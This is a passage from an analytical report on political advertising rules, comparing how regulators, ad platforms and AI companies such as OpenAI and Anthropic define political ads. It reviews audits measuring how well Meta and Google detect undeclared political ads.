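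The proposal went no further. In October 2024 Carr said he did not expect any rule before the election, according to Neenan (2024) in *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*. He became the FCC's chairman in January 2025. As of June 2026, federal law still did not regulate deepfakes in political ads, although more than 30 states had passed laws of some type, according to a law firm's guide, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). By October the FCC was considering loosening its rules on political calls. It had invited comments on a request by the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organisations make unsolicited calls to mobile phones with artificial voices, Swenson (2026) reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*.

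In September 2024, the FEC responded to a petition from the consumer group Public Citizen by declining to write a new regulation. It instead issued an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads existing law without creating a new duty. That law forbids candidates from fraudulently pretending to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, and forbids anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money. The FEC said the law applies whatever technology the impostor uses.

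The reading is sensible but narrow. It does not cover an outside group that circulates a fake video of a candidate without asking for money. About seven months later, the commission lost the quorum it would need to enforce even that. In July 2026, according to CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), two House members, one from each party, asked the FEC for help with artificial intelligence in elections, but it could not issue any rules at the time.

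### What carries over to AI tools

The magic words test failed because advertisers could drop the words without weakening their ads, and a keyword block on prompts or a self-declared political category has the same weakness. The calendar test suggests that a rule is harder to evade when it relies on features a manipulator needs, such as a candidate's name or face shortly before a vote. But a company that copied it would face the same complaint that Wisconsin Right to Life made, and it would still miss a front group's ad about energy prices that names nobody and runs months before the election.

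Asking customers to identify themselves also works poorly for AI companies, which, like broadcast stations, will learn only what the customer chooses to say. But an AI company has more freedom than the regulator had. *NAB v. FCC* limits what one agency may order under one statute. It doesn't bar a private firm from searching public registers, demanding the names of a client's owners or refusing a client that will not give them.

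Broadcast ads and AI tools differ most in who sells them. A television station holds a federal licence and sells a limited amount of airtime. Its staff can see the finished ad before it runs, and a candidate who wants to reach its audience has to deal with the station or one of a few rivals. A supplier of AI tools needs no such licence, has many rivals and often never sees the finished ad. Scherer had already described this problem within television. In 2020, ads on internet-connected sets fell outside the FCC's disclosure rules, and software was replacing sales staff, though the law depends on their conversations with buyers.

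Broadcast law also differs from Meta's 2023 bar in that commercial stations must give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime and may not censor what they say. The American record therefore doesn't show what happens when a seller turns politicians away altogether.

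## How different rules define political advertising

Broadcast disclaimer rules covered more or fewer ads depending on how the law defined a political message. Online ad sellers and AI companies each write their own definition, so companies can disagree about whether the same ad is political.

### Ad platforms and EU law

Meta's definition is the broadest. It covers ads by or about candidates and parties, neutral reminders to vote, and any ad about a social issue in the place where the ad runs.

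Meta's social issues category depends on lists of sensitive topics. Kubinec and Mahajan (2025), in *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, report that Meta has drawn up lists for the EU and fourteen countries, and that environmental politics is on all of them. The category covers ads that "seek to influence public opinion" on these topics through discussion, debate or advocacy, not every ad that mentions them. An ad that sells a heat pump on price probably wouldn't count, but one that urges households to give up gas for the climate's sake probably would. News publishers that Meta has identified can run political ads without its authorization. In the EU, Meta refuses all political ads except election authorities' notices about how to vote or register.

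Google's *Political content* has separate rules for each country. In the United States, an election ad is one that features a federal or state officeholder or candidate, a party, or a state ballot measure that has qualified for the ballot. The US rules have no category for issues, so an ad calling for a carbon tax is an ordinary ad if it names no politician, party or measure. In India and Israel, the buyer's identity also counts. Once an advertiser there declares itself a party, a candidate or a sitting member of parliament, Google treats every ad from its account as an election ad, which comes close to a customer-category definition. During Canadian federal elections, Google refuses any ad on an issue with which a federal party, member or candidate "is associated", which covers most public issues.

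The EU political advertising regulation uses both the buyer and the purpose to define political ads. According to Google's summary, an ad is political if it comes from a political actor, such as a party, a candidate, an officeholder or a member of a government, unless it is purely private or commercial. Anyone else's ad is political if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, voting behaviour, or the making of a law or regulation. Official voting notices and neutral public information from governments are exempt. Google's own EU ban is broader than the law because it also covers ads that merely feature a party or a national officeholder.

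### How OpenAI and Anthropic narrowed their rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "political campaigning" and lobbying without defining either. The definition of campaigning, in OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, covers making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that argues, openly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Banned examples include campaign emails, social media posts, chatbots that talk to voters, and messages written for particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. Nobody may use the models to decide which voter gets which message. A campaign may still ask for help with a speech, script or slogan that a person will deliver.

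OpenAI does not give a numerical threshold for "scaled". Two hundred versions of an ad for two hundred towns are clearly scaled, but it is less clear whether one video is scaled if a campaign pays to show it to a million people. OpenAI suggests that campaigns ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution. The single video might be allowed under that test, although a campaign lawyer who read only the short policy would probably advise against making it.

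OpenAI's concern with scale is older than the help article. Its March 2023 policy singled out high volumes of campaign material and material aimed at particular demographic groups. In January 2024 the company said it would not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more about how persuasive its tools were. OpenAI still allows internal campaign work because, according to the help article, campaigns spend much of their time on research, planning and compliance, and help with these tasks frees staff to meet voters.

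These definitions have mattered more since April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and would instead rely on its terms of service and monitoring.

Anthropic began with a broader ban and has since dropped more of it. In *Updating our usage policy*, the company said it had always prohibited campaigning and lobbying, and it defined both more clearly. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, barred everyone from using its products to advocate for "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Read literally, that barred a student from using them to write a speech for a school debate on nuclear power.

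Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (August 2025) announced the end of the blanket ban. Users had told the company that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025, the rules prohibited deceptive uses, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting.

The ban on targeting lasted about fourteen months. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, found that the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterms, dropped the clause against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". That version also added a section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had seen state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and news sites, and that its rules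 against this had been scattered across several sections.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids users to hide who is sponsoring a message meant to influence opinion, to pose as a real candidate or news outlet, or to send voters mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin. Anthropic adds that the policy does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". A consultant who uses AI to write a different honest appeal for each group of voters would break OpenAI's rule but apparently not Anthropic's.

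Anthropic's prohibitions closely match political manipulation itself, so the company hardly needs to define political advertising. But it does need to recognise deception, which a prompt often doesn't reveal. A request for a leaflet from a local parents' group looks the same whether or not the group exists. Narrower rules therefore avoid restricting honest users but make violations harder to detect.

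### Six ads under five rules

Six invented ads show how much the definitions differ. A candidate for the US Senate runs a video asking for votes. An oil company advertises its spending on carbon capture without mentioning any law or politician. A climate charity replies that the company's claims are misleading and asks people to support a carbon tax bill. A non-partisan group reminds people to vote on Tuesday. A health department explains where to get a flu vaccine. A newspaper pays to promote a story about a senator's record.

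The answers below apply the rules' current wording and are not rulings by the companies. The answers for Meta, Google and the EU regulation cover whether the ad is political, while those for OpenAI and Anthropic cover whether the advertiser may make the ad with the company's models.

| Ad | Meta | Google (US) | EU regulation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's video | Political | Political | Political | Script for a person to speak: yes; many versions: no | Yes, if honest |
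| Oil company's climate ad | Political if it joins the climate debate | Not political | Political only if designed to influence a law or vote | Yes, unless it counts as lobbying | Yes, if honest |
| Charity's reply | Political | Not political | Political | Unclear; may count as lobbying | Yes, if honest |
| Reminder to vote | Political | Not political | Probably political | Yes, if it favours no side | Yes, if accurate |
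| Flu vaccine notice | Political if it argues about health policy | Not political | Exempt if it only informs | Yes | Yes, if accurate |
| Newspaper's story | Political, but an identified publisher needs no authorization | Political if the ad features the senator | Political only if designed to influence a law or vote | Yes, unless it campaigns | Yes, if accurate |

The three advertising definitions give the same result only for the candidate's video. The reminder to vote counts as political under Meta's definition, and probably under the EU's, because the regulation's exemption for encouraging turnout covers official sources, not private groups. Meta's 2023 bar would have prevented the group from using an AI-generated background for a message that almost nobody disputes.

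The newspaper might have to verify with Google as an election advertiser if the ad shows the senator's face. Google's Canadian rules exempt news organisations that promote their election coverage, but its US rules list no such exemption. According to Rijo, Anthropic has loosened its rules on news by no longer counting automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use, which had required human review and a disclosure that AI was involved.

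The oil company and the charity disagree about the same subject, but the regulation may class only the charity's ad as political. OpenAI's lobbying ban could also treat them differently, depending on what OpenAI means by lobbying. Meta's broad definition and Google's narrow US one are more likely to treat the two sides alike. The definitions that treat them differently depend on whether an ad seeks to change the law.

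### The quarrel over Twitter's ban

That difference was at the centre of a dispute in 2019. On 30 October, Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, announced that the company would stop selling political ads worldwide. He explained that he had considered refusing only candidates' ads, but issue ads would have offered a way round the ban, and it seemed unfair to let everyone except candidates pay to promote their causes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, then running for president, objected that oil companies could still buy ads defending themselves while groups fighting climate change could not buy ads holding those companies to account.

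Twitter's final rules, published in mid-November, partly addressed the objection. The company banned ads that referred to candidates, parties, officials, elections, legislation, regulation or court rulings. It allowed certified advertisers to run ads about causes such as the environment, but limited how precisely they could target an audience. Businesses could not run cause ads whose main aim was to change law or policy. A charity could now run ads warning about rising temperatures, and an oil company could run ads praising its wind farms, but neither could refer to legislation in them.

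Much of Warren's complaint holds even though the rule formally treats advertisers equally. A company content with the present law loses little when it cannot name a bill, but a charity that wants a new law cannot include the most useful sentence in its ad. The imbalance is smaller when a company is fighting a particular regulation, because the rule then also blocks something the company wants to say. Nobody has measured which situation is more common, so the objection rests on reasoning about the rule.

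A broad definition that covers both ads still leaves the imbalance in place if the penalty is losing an AI tool. A campaigning charity would lose the tool for nearly all its work, because almost everything it advertises may concern a social issue. The oil company would keep it for ads about petrol stations, loyalty cards and jobs.

### Who runs climate ads

The 2025 study by Kubinec and Mahajan gives some idea of who buys issue ads. They searched about 11 million ads from Meta's political archive for climate-related terms in several languages and removed ads for particular candidates and campaigns, which left about 1.18 million. Human coders then compared the names of Facebook pages with lists of fossil fuel producers and interest groups tied to them, and found 233 pages with a known link to the industry.

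Few of the ads came directly from the producers. In the English-language data, the researchers identified 18 pages belonging to fossil fuel companies or their affiliates. Those pages had run 2,155 ads, of which only 240 were about climate change. The researchers classed messages that steer the public away from costly climate policies as political greenwashing, and they report that much of this advertising ran through organisations that did not disclose their links to the industry. A seller that refused oil companies as customers would miss those organisations unless it knew who paid for them.

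In the same study, three research assistants checked a random sample of 1,000 ads for false or misleading statements about climate impact. Based on their coding, an estimated 1.6% were greenwashing (with a margin of 0.9% to 2.5%). At that rate, a seller that closed a tool to every climate advertiser would turn away about sixty other ads for each misleading one, though some of the sixty may mislead in ways the assistants were not looking for.

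Both findings depend on Meta's archive, which contains only ads that advertisers declared as political or that Meta caught. Oil company ads that were neither declared nor caught are missing, so 2,155 is probably an undercount. The number of ads is also a poor measure of spending or audience, since one expensive ad can reach more people than hundreds of cheap ones.

### Whether people agree on what is political

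People applying a definition of political advertising often disagree about issue ads. Vera Sosnovik and Oana Goga's *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads* (2021) compared the judgments of ordinary people, advertisers and platforms and found significant disagreement, mainly over which ads address social issues.

A later study, *On Detecting Policy-Related Political Ads* (Sosnovik, Kessi and colleagues, 2023), measured how often people disagree on a related question, which policy topics an ad covers. It used ads from Meta's political archive, collected during the 2022 French election period, and paid 762 people to sort 4,465 of them by topic. Three people labelled each ad, and on 16% of the ads they did not agree on any topic. Two doctoral students with expert knowledge independently labelled 431 of the ads and disagreed on 10% before discussing them.

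The researchers compared the paid workers' labels with the experts' using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when labels match no more often than chance and 1 when they match perfectly. Agreement was much lower for ads that touched on more than two topics, and these were just over half of the 431 ads.

| Topic | All ads | Ads with one or two topics | Ads with more than two topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
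| Environment | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Human rights | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Economy | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

An oil company's ad about clean energy and local jobs is the kind of ad that gets low agreement scores on topic. These scores do not measure agreement on whether an ad is political, because every ad in the sample was already in Meta's political archive. They overstate the problem for Meta in one respect, since an ad about jobs or the environment can fall in its political category whichever topic is chosen. They understate it in another way, because the sample left out the hardest cases, such as product ads with a faint political message.

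Using software does not settle these disagreements. Kubinec and Mahajan gave six small open language models the same instructions as their research assistants, and the models strongly tended to find greenwashing where the assistants did not. Even after the researchers combined the models' answers with other evidence, they could classify only about 22% of the ads with high confidence. A company that used such a model to police a broad category would probably block more ads than human reviewers would.

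### Why a broad category can still be right

Narrow definitions of political advertising have worked poorly. When US law covered only express calls to vote for or against a candidate, sponsors avoided the law by leaving out such calls. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that a Russian operation had bought about 3,000 ads. Most mentioned neither the election nor a candidate, and dealt with divisive subjects such as race, immigration and guns. Google's current US definition would have missed most of the ads.

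In a more recent example, the greenwashing ads that Kubinec and Mahajan studied were aimed at left-leaning communities where fossil fuel companies own assets. They found comparatively little evidence of attempts to move national opinion. A company can try to protect a pipeline or a drilling permit this way without naming a politician. Researchers could detect the pattern only because Meta archives issue ads with details of the audience each advertiser chose.

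How broad a definition should be depends on what happens to the ads it covers. If Meta wrongly classes a museum's ad as political, the museum has to verify its identity and add a line saying who paid. If the same mistake blocks the museum from a useful AI tool, the public learns nothing. Meta used one definition for both purposes in 2023. A platform could instead keep a broad definition for disclaimers and its ad archive, and deny access to AI tools only for a much narrower set of deceptive practices.

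OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer options than ad platforms. They run no archive of political ads made with their models and cannot print a sponsor's name on a leaflet that someone else distributes. They can mostly only allow a use, block it or close the account, so adding topics to their definition of political advertising leads to more refusals. That is a good reason to keep the definition narrow, but they then depend on ad platforms to catch the issue ads that their own rules allow.

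## Audits of how well platforms recognise political ads

AI companies with narrow rules rely on ad platforms to catch undeclared political ads, which meet a platform's definition of political but were not declared by their buyers. Outside researchers have audited how often platforms catch these ads by collecting a large number of ads, deciding which are political, and comparing their decisions with the platform's.

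Audits mainly measure recall, the share of undeclared political ads that the platform caught, and precision, the share of flagged ads that were political. If 100 undeclared political ads are running and a platform flags 50 ads, 20 of them political, its recall is 20% and its precision is 40%.

Political ads that a platform misses are hard to study because they disappear from public view when their campaigns end. Facebook archives the ads it recognises as political, but at the time of the main audits it showed other ads only while they were running. Researchers have to copy ads while they are live, collect them from volunteers' browsers, or place test ads themselves.

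### Facebook in 2020 and 2021

The largest of these audits is *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022). It started with every Facebook page that had recently run at least one political ad in the 71 countries where Facebook published a list of such advertisers. From July 2020 to February 2021, software visited each page's entry in Facebook's ad library about once a day and copied the ads then running. Fourteen days after an ad first appeared, the software checked whether Facebook had classed it as political. The audit collected 4.2 million political ads and 29.6 million other ads from 215,030 advertisers.

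Because all ads by candidates and parties count as political, the researchers could find missed ads by looking at who ran them, without judging millions of ads one by one. They used election registers, curated lists and the categories that page owners choose for themselves to identify 102,617 pages that clearly belonged to political actors. They counted an ad from these pages as missed if the owner had not declared it and Facebook had not flagged it, and found 116,963 such ads.

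Over the same period, Facebook flagged 72,678 undeclared ads from all kinds of pages as political. Three researchers read a random sample of 300 flagged ads from the United States. They judged 166 (55%) not political and 65 political, and could not agree on the other 69. Applying that share to all flagged ads gives about 40,191 false positives and leaves 32,487 correctly flagged ads.

These counts produce very different headline figures, depending on which count is divided by which. The 83% below comes from *Summary of findings* by Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University group that took part in the audit.

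| Figure | Calculation | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 61% more missed than detected | 116,963 ÷ 72,678 = 1.61 | Misses with all flags, right or wrong |
| 83% wrong decisions | (116,963 + 40,191) ÷ 189,641 | All errors with all ads that Facebook flagged or missed |
| 22% caught | 32,487 ÷ (32,487 + 116,963) | Correct flags with all undeclared political ads found |
| 4.9% caught | 6,010 ÷ 122,973 | Flags with undeclared ads, on clearly political pages only |
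| 4.5% missed | 116,963 ÷ 2,593,727 | Misses with all ads from clearly political pages, declared or not |

The 22% recall figure is a generous estimate for two reasons. First, its 32,487 correct catches include ads on which the three readers disagreed. Counting only the ads they agreed were political leaves about 15,700 catches and a recall of about 12%. Second, it combines catches from all pages with misses from clearly political pages alone, so it omits any issue ads from charities or companies that Facebook missed. On clearly political pages, where catches and misses come from the same group, recall was 4.9%.

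However, none of these figures covers Facebook's first review, before an ad runs, because ads refused at that stage never enter the library. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States before the 2020 election because the advertisers had not completed its authorization process. Some were probably repeated attempts to run the same ad, but the first review may have stopped many more undeclared ads than got through. Facebook's overall recall was therefore higher than 22%, by an unknown amount.

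### Why some countries look 53 times worse

Le Pochat and colleagues also found that Facebook missed political ads up to 53 times more often in other countries than in the United States. On pages whose owners had chosen a political category, it missed up to 45% of all ads in Malaysia, the worst country, and 0.85% in the United States.

Much of the difference between Facebook's results in the United States and worldwide may come from the advertisers rather than from Facebook's skill. In the United States, advertisers that were clearly political declared almost all their ads. Of the 11,356 they did not declare, Facebook flagged 416, or 3.7%, slightly worse than its worldwide rate of 4.9%.

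The low American miss rate therefore depends on voluntary declarations, and a customer restriction can give campaigns less reason to make them. In 2020, a campaign that declared its ads had to pass an identity check and include a disclaimer. Under Meta's 2023 bar, it also lost the use of an AI tool. If campaigns responded by declaring fewer ads, Meta would have to rely more on detection.

The formula for manipulation again uses invented starting values of 0.4 for the share of manipulation made with the tool and 0.8 for the share of blocked work that moves elsewhere. If Meta recognises 95% of political pages' ads, the share that were declared or caught in 2020, the restriction cuts manipulation by 7.6%. If nobody declares and Meta catches only 4.9%, the cut is 0.4%. These estimates are rough because the formula counts customers and the audit counts ads.

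### What Facebook flagged by mistake

About a quarter of the 300 flagged ads in the sample were for ordinary products or services, usually with no obvious reason for the flag. Another 42 wrongly flagged ads were about COVID-19 or health. The researchers attributed only six errors to a misleading word, such as the shop name "Mayors". They disagreed among themselves about ads such as a property listing whose photograph showed a candidate's sign in the yard.

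Facebook wrongly flagged 40,191 ads, about 0.14% of the 29.6 million non-political ads. That error rate is about a seventh of the 1% assumed in the invented example of a restriction's drawbacks, yet 55% of the ads Facebook flagged were not political. The worldwide count assumes that Facebook was as precise elsewhere as in the United States, which the researchers doubt.

Many of the flags came late. Facebook caught 40% of the flagged ads within a day, but 5,885 ads ran for more than a week before it flagged them, and it probably flagged another 49,263 only after they had stopped running. A late flag still puts an ad in the public archive, but it doesn't help enforce a tool restriction, because the advertiser has already used the tool.

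### Advertisers who stopped declaring

The audit also covered Facebook's temporary ban in the United States, which blocked new political ads in the week before the vote of 3 November 2020 and all political ads from 4 November until 4 March 2021. After the election, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ads. The researchers inferred from the pages' history that these ads were very likely political, so the total may include some that were not. Among the ads that Facebook missed from clearly political pages, they also found undeclared ads run after the election by a US senator and former presidential primary candidate who had spent almost $10 million on advertising.

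Having ads flagged changed little for most advertisers. Of the 75 pages with the most flagged ads, 22 declared more of their ads as political afterwards, 12 of them only briefly, and all 75 kept advertising. Among pages with a flagged ad, 3.3% later disappeared from Facebook, compared with 7.2% of all pages in the audit. Le Pochat and colleagues recommended temporary advertising bans for repeat offenders and closer monitoring of pages that list themselves as political. Facebook's reviewers apparently did not use those listings.

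### Volunteers' browsers in Brazil

The 2022 audit could not include pages that had never declared a political ad and never been caught, and a careful front group would try to stay in that position. Silva, Vaz de Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Facebook Ads Monitor*, avoided this gap by collecting ads from the people who saw them. For the 2018 Brazilian elections, they built a browser extension that copied the ads in a volunteer's Facebook feed. More than 2,000 people installed it and 715 used it actively.

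The researchers then trained a program to recognise political ads, using about 10,000 political ads, nearly all from Facebook's library, and about 10,000 others that volunteers had labelled as non-political. The program marked 835 of 38,110 ads from the campaign period, or 2.2%, as political.

Le Pochat and colleagues compare that 2.2% with their own miss rate for Brazil, but the two figures measure different things. The extension could not capture declared political ads, so Silva and colleagues' sample of 38,110 ads contains none. The 2.2% is the share of these undeclared ads that were political, and the share of political ads that went undeclared could be much higher or lower.

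The count of 835 is probably too low, because the researchers set a very high confidence threshold for flagging an ad. In tests at that threshold, the program found 78% of political ads. When the researchers checked 300 of the flagged ads by hand, 19 were not political, including one for an ice-cream shop that presented its products as candidates. Correcting for both kinds of error gives about 1,000 undeclared political ads.

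Some of these advertisers had followed the law but skipped Facebook's declaration. The text of 90 of the ads included the words "electoral advertising" or "political advertising" and the tax number that Brazilian law required. Others had more reason to hide, because only parties and politicians could lawfully buy electoral ads, and 28 of the 232 advertisers whose political ads the researchers checked were not parties, politicians or news organisations. Counting undeclared ads as a measure of manipulation would treat both groups alike.

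### Harmless ads as a test

Researchers can also test a platform by buying ads themselves. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021) measured how often Facebook and Google blocked ads that were not about the election before the 2018 US midterms. The researchers' software wrote ads that a reviewer might mistake for political ones. Some sold albums by musicians who shared a candidate's surname. Others promoted Veterans Day parades, or urged people to visit a national park before climate change destroyed it. Seven people placed 477 of these ads in September and October.

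Facebook blocked 10 of 238 ads, or 4.2%, and nine of those were for parks or parades. The climate wording in the park ads is close to a real social issue, so some of these errors are understandable. Facebook reversed both decisions that the researchers appealed.

Google blocked none of the 239 ads it received. This does not show that its review was accurate, because a company that never enforced its rules would also have blocked none. Google's election rules in the United States also do not cover issue ads, so its reviewers had little reason to block an ad for a parade. Matias and colleagues did not test whether either company let real campaign ads through, because their university's charitable status barred them from campaigning and the ads might have influenced voters.

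Facebook's 4.2% is the share of harmless but confusing ads that it blocked, while the 55% from 2020 is the share of flagged ads that were not political, so both can be true of the same system. The 4.2% is more useful to a museum or a parade organiser because it is closer to their risk of losing a tool by mistake.

### How reliable the ad libraries are

Most audits take at least some of their data from the ad library, which has had serious faults. *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, 2020) covers 3.7 million US political ads from May 2018 to June 2019. Of these, 357,099 had run without a disclaimer before Facebook caught them, and 54.6% of the pages in the library had never provided a disclaimer.

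About 10% of political ads in that study lacked a disclaimer, compared with 1.7% in the worldwide audit of 2020 and 2021. Le Pochat and colleagues suggest that the share fell because more advertisers had learned the rules. But it would also have fallen if Facebook had become worse at catching undeclared ads, and their 14-day limit on detections also lowers the later figure.

Edelson and colleagues also found that thousands of ads had vanished from the library. Some removals were corrections. In a sample of 300 withdrawn ads, 79% did not appear to meet Facebook's definition of political, though others came from candidates for office. Facebook had removed many more by accident, and it restored 46,210 after the researchers contacted it. A later failure made 40% of the library's ads inaccessible, and Facebook did not announce it.

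Despite these faults, the library helped expose hidden coordination. Edelson and colleagues used a method related to spam detection to group similar advertisers, and found 16 clusters of pages that were probably inauthentic and had spent more than $4 million on political ads. They could find these clusters only because Facebook had archived the ads.

The platforms' ad archives are still incomplete. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) reported that Google had deleted seven years of European political ad history when it withdrew from that market. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026), a study of Hungary's April 2026 election, reported that Meta's library does not record when the company classed an ad as political. It also found that political labels appeared on ads that had already stopped running. The library often leaves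 unclear whether Meta removed an ad or its campaign ended. Outsiders therefore can't measure how quickly Meta recognises political ads.

### Whether detection has improved

The EU's Digital Services Act has made it easier to audit how many political ads Meta misses, because Meta now provides data on all ads aimed at EU countries, not only the ones it knows to be political. Bouchaud and Liénard (2024), in *Beyond the Guidelines*, used this data for 16 countries and estimated that Meta caught 7.7% of undeclared political ads. More than 60% of the ads that Meta treated as political did not fit its own guidelines for political ads.

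*No Embargo In Sight*, an April 2024 report by Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, put the share caught below 5% and found weaker enforcement in less widely spoken languages. It also described a pro-Russian propaganda campaign that had reached more than 38 million users in four countries. Bouchaud led both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Still, their results are close to the 4.9% that Le Pochat and colleagues found on clearly political pages, and give no sign that detection improved between 2021 and 2024.

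Evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from individual European elections after Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU. Of the political ads that researchers identified in Cyprus, Meta removed less than 1% while they were still active, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*. That figure may exclude ads that Meta recognised only after they had stopped running. In the Netherlands, the researcher Fabio Votta noted in Dutch News' *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"* that accounts can identify themselves as political parties, which should make their ads obvious to Meta. In 2022, Le Pochat and colleagues had already recommended using that signal.

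Wrongful ad rejections also continued. In SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*, the Croatian fact-checking outlet Faktograf said that Meta approved none of its ads immediately after the ban began, although the outlet later managed to relaunch its campaigns.

The Hungarian case shows that recognising each ad may not be enough. A Facebook page called "Dog Adventures" ran 121 ads using five AI-generated videos that promoted a tiny satirical party and attacked the main opposition party. Nobody identified the page's operators, and the satirical party denied any connection. Meta classed all 121 ads as political. But in 111 of the 116 cases that Voltsichina and colleagues could check, the same video was back in a new ad by the next day. At one point 17 ads were running the same video, so removing one left the others in place. Meta would have had perfect recall on this page by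 the 2022 audit's measure, yet the campaign continued for 50 days.

In the same election, the Budapest research institute Political Capital reported 15 ads to Google that were substantially the same as material Meta had already removed, and Google removed none of them.

### Meta's detection of AI-made media

Since June 2026, Meta has automatically detected media made with outside AI tools using "industry-standard signals", according to *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025, since updated). Social Media Today quotes a company statement listing C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a record of origin to a media file, as one of these signals. When a tool writes such a record into an image, Meta can read it and label the image.

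This method works only if the tool writes the record and the file still contains it when it reaches Meta. Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot of the generated image. The system is therefore likely to label honest advertisers who use mainstream tools and miss people who want to hide their use of AI. Political advertisers must still disclose realistic AI content. Meta rejects ads when it finds that the advertiser did not disclose, and may penalise repeat offenders.

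No published audit gives a recall or false positive rate for the new system. Researchers have a similar problem measuring AI use themselves. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) relied on writing style and image-detection models because it lacked such records, and it reports that AI content is hard to detect at scale with these methods. Voltsichina and colleagues could not tell from Meta's library whether viewers of the Hungarian videos had seen an AI label. Political Capital's 2026 policy paper on the same election listed weak detection of AI-made political content among the platforms' failings, but it dates from April, before Meta's system started. Researchers could test the system by placing harmless ads made with known tools, removing the record from half of them, and counting how many are labelled.

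Better AI detection could help Meta enforce its disclosure rule, but it would not by itself identify political customers. A shoe company and a candidate can use the same image generator and get the same label, so restricting customers by category also requires Meta to recognise which ads are political.

### From ads to prompts

All these audits measure how well a platform recognises ads, and an AI company often has less information to work with. Kubinec and Mahajan describe how Meta's software reviews an ad's images, video, text, target audience and linked web page, and how staff review some ads by hand. Meta still missed most undeclared ads from pages that openly belonged to politicians. The maker of an image generator may see only a request for a picture of an elderly woman at a kitchen table covered in bills. The picture could be for a pensions charity, an energy company or an attack on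 a finance minister.

An AI company sometimes has information that an ad platform lacks. A chatbot user may explain the purpose of a leaflet, ask for five drafts and name the district where volunteers will deliver it. Recall could therefore be higher for a chatbot than for an ad platform, at least among users who don't try to hide what they are doing. Researchers can't test this by auditing ads, and outsiders can't collect other people's prompts the way they collect ads.

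The audits also do not measure manipulation. Most of the undetected political ads in the 2022 count came from politicians' and parties' own pages, where readers could see whose message it was. A platform could detect all of these and still miss ads from a front group. An audit of deception would need a sample of ads whose sponsors the researchers already knew, perhaps from leaked documents or court cases, and would check how many the platform had flagged.

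Timing also matters more for an AI tool than for an ad platform. According to Kubinec and Mahajan, Meta reviews ads monthly and sometimes reclassifies them, so it can correct an early mistake while an ad is still running. An AI company that later discovers that a customer was a campaign can close the account, but the customer keeps the pictures it has already made.

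## What happened where platforms banned political ads

Some platforms have gone further than Meta's 2023 bar and refused to sell political ads at all. These bans are the closest thing to an experiment on restricting customers by category, because they deny political buyers something they value, and ad libraries record part of what those buyers did next. But the bans weren't designed as research, so there is no matched group of countries without one, and any before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed in the same months.

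An ad ban ought to work better than a ban on an AI tool. The seller sees the finished ad, which makes political customers easier to recognise, and those customers have fewer alternatives. Few services besides Facebook can show a video to a large share of Hungarian voters within days. In the earlier formula, r should be higher and k lower. If political customers often get around ad bans, they will probably get around bans on AI tools even more often.

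### Washington State and TikTok

Washington State requires companies that sell political ads to keep records of who paid for them and show those records to anyone who asks. In 2018 Google and Facebook banned ads for state and local campaigns there, but such ads kept running, and the disclosure law still applied to them. Google paid more than $400,000 in 2021 to settle a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, and in 2022 a judge ordered Meta to pay almost $25 million for failing to hand over records.

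TikTok has refused political ads worldwide since 2019. In 2021 researchers at the Mozilla Foundation identified more than a dozen American TikTok creators with ties, often undisclosed, to political organisations. When a campaign pays the creator instead of the platform, the message never goes through ad review. Global Witness, a campaign group, tested the review by submitting ads with false claims about US elections and withdrawing them before anyone saw them. TikTok approved about 90% of them in 2022 and four out of eight in 2024. The samples were small, but a working ban would have stopped all of these ads because they were both political and false.

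The European Commission has since opened proceedings against TikTok over its enforcement of its ban on political ads. According to Tech Policy Press, one reason was that Romania cancelled a presidential election over suspected manipulation through paid TikTok campaigns.

### What the EU bans removed

Google stopped selling political ads in the European Union on 22 September 2025 and Meta on 6 October, just before the EU political advertising regulation applied in full. The regulation allows these ads but requires sellers to disclose who paid and how the audience was chosen, and it restricts the use of personal data for targeting. Meta complained of legal uncertainty and said that the targeting limits would make ads less effective. *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online campaigning, suggests that Meta stopped because it could not guarantee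 that sensitive data, such as political opinions, played no part in choosing who saw an ad.

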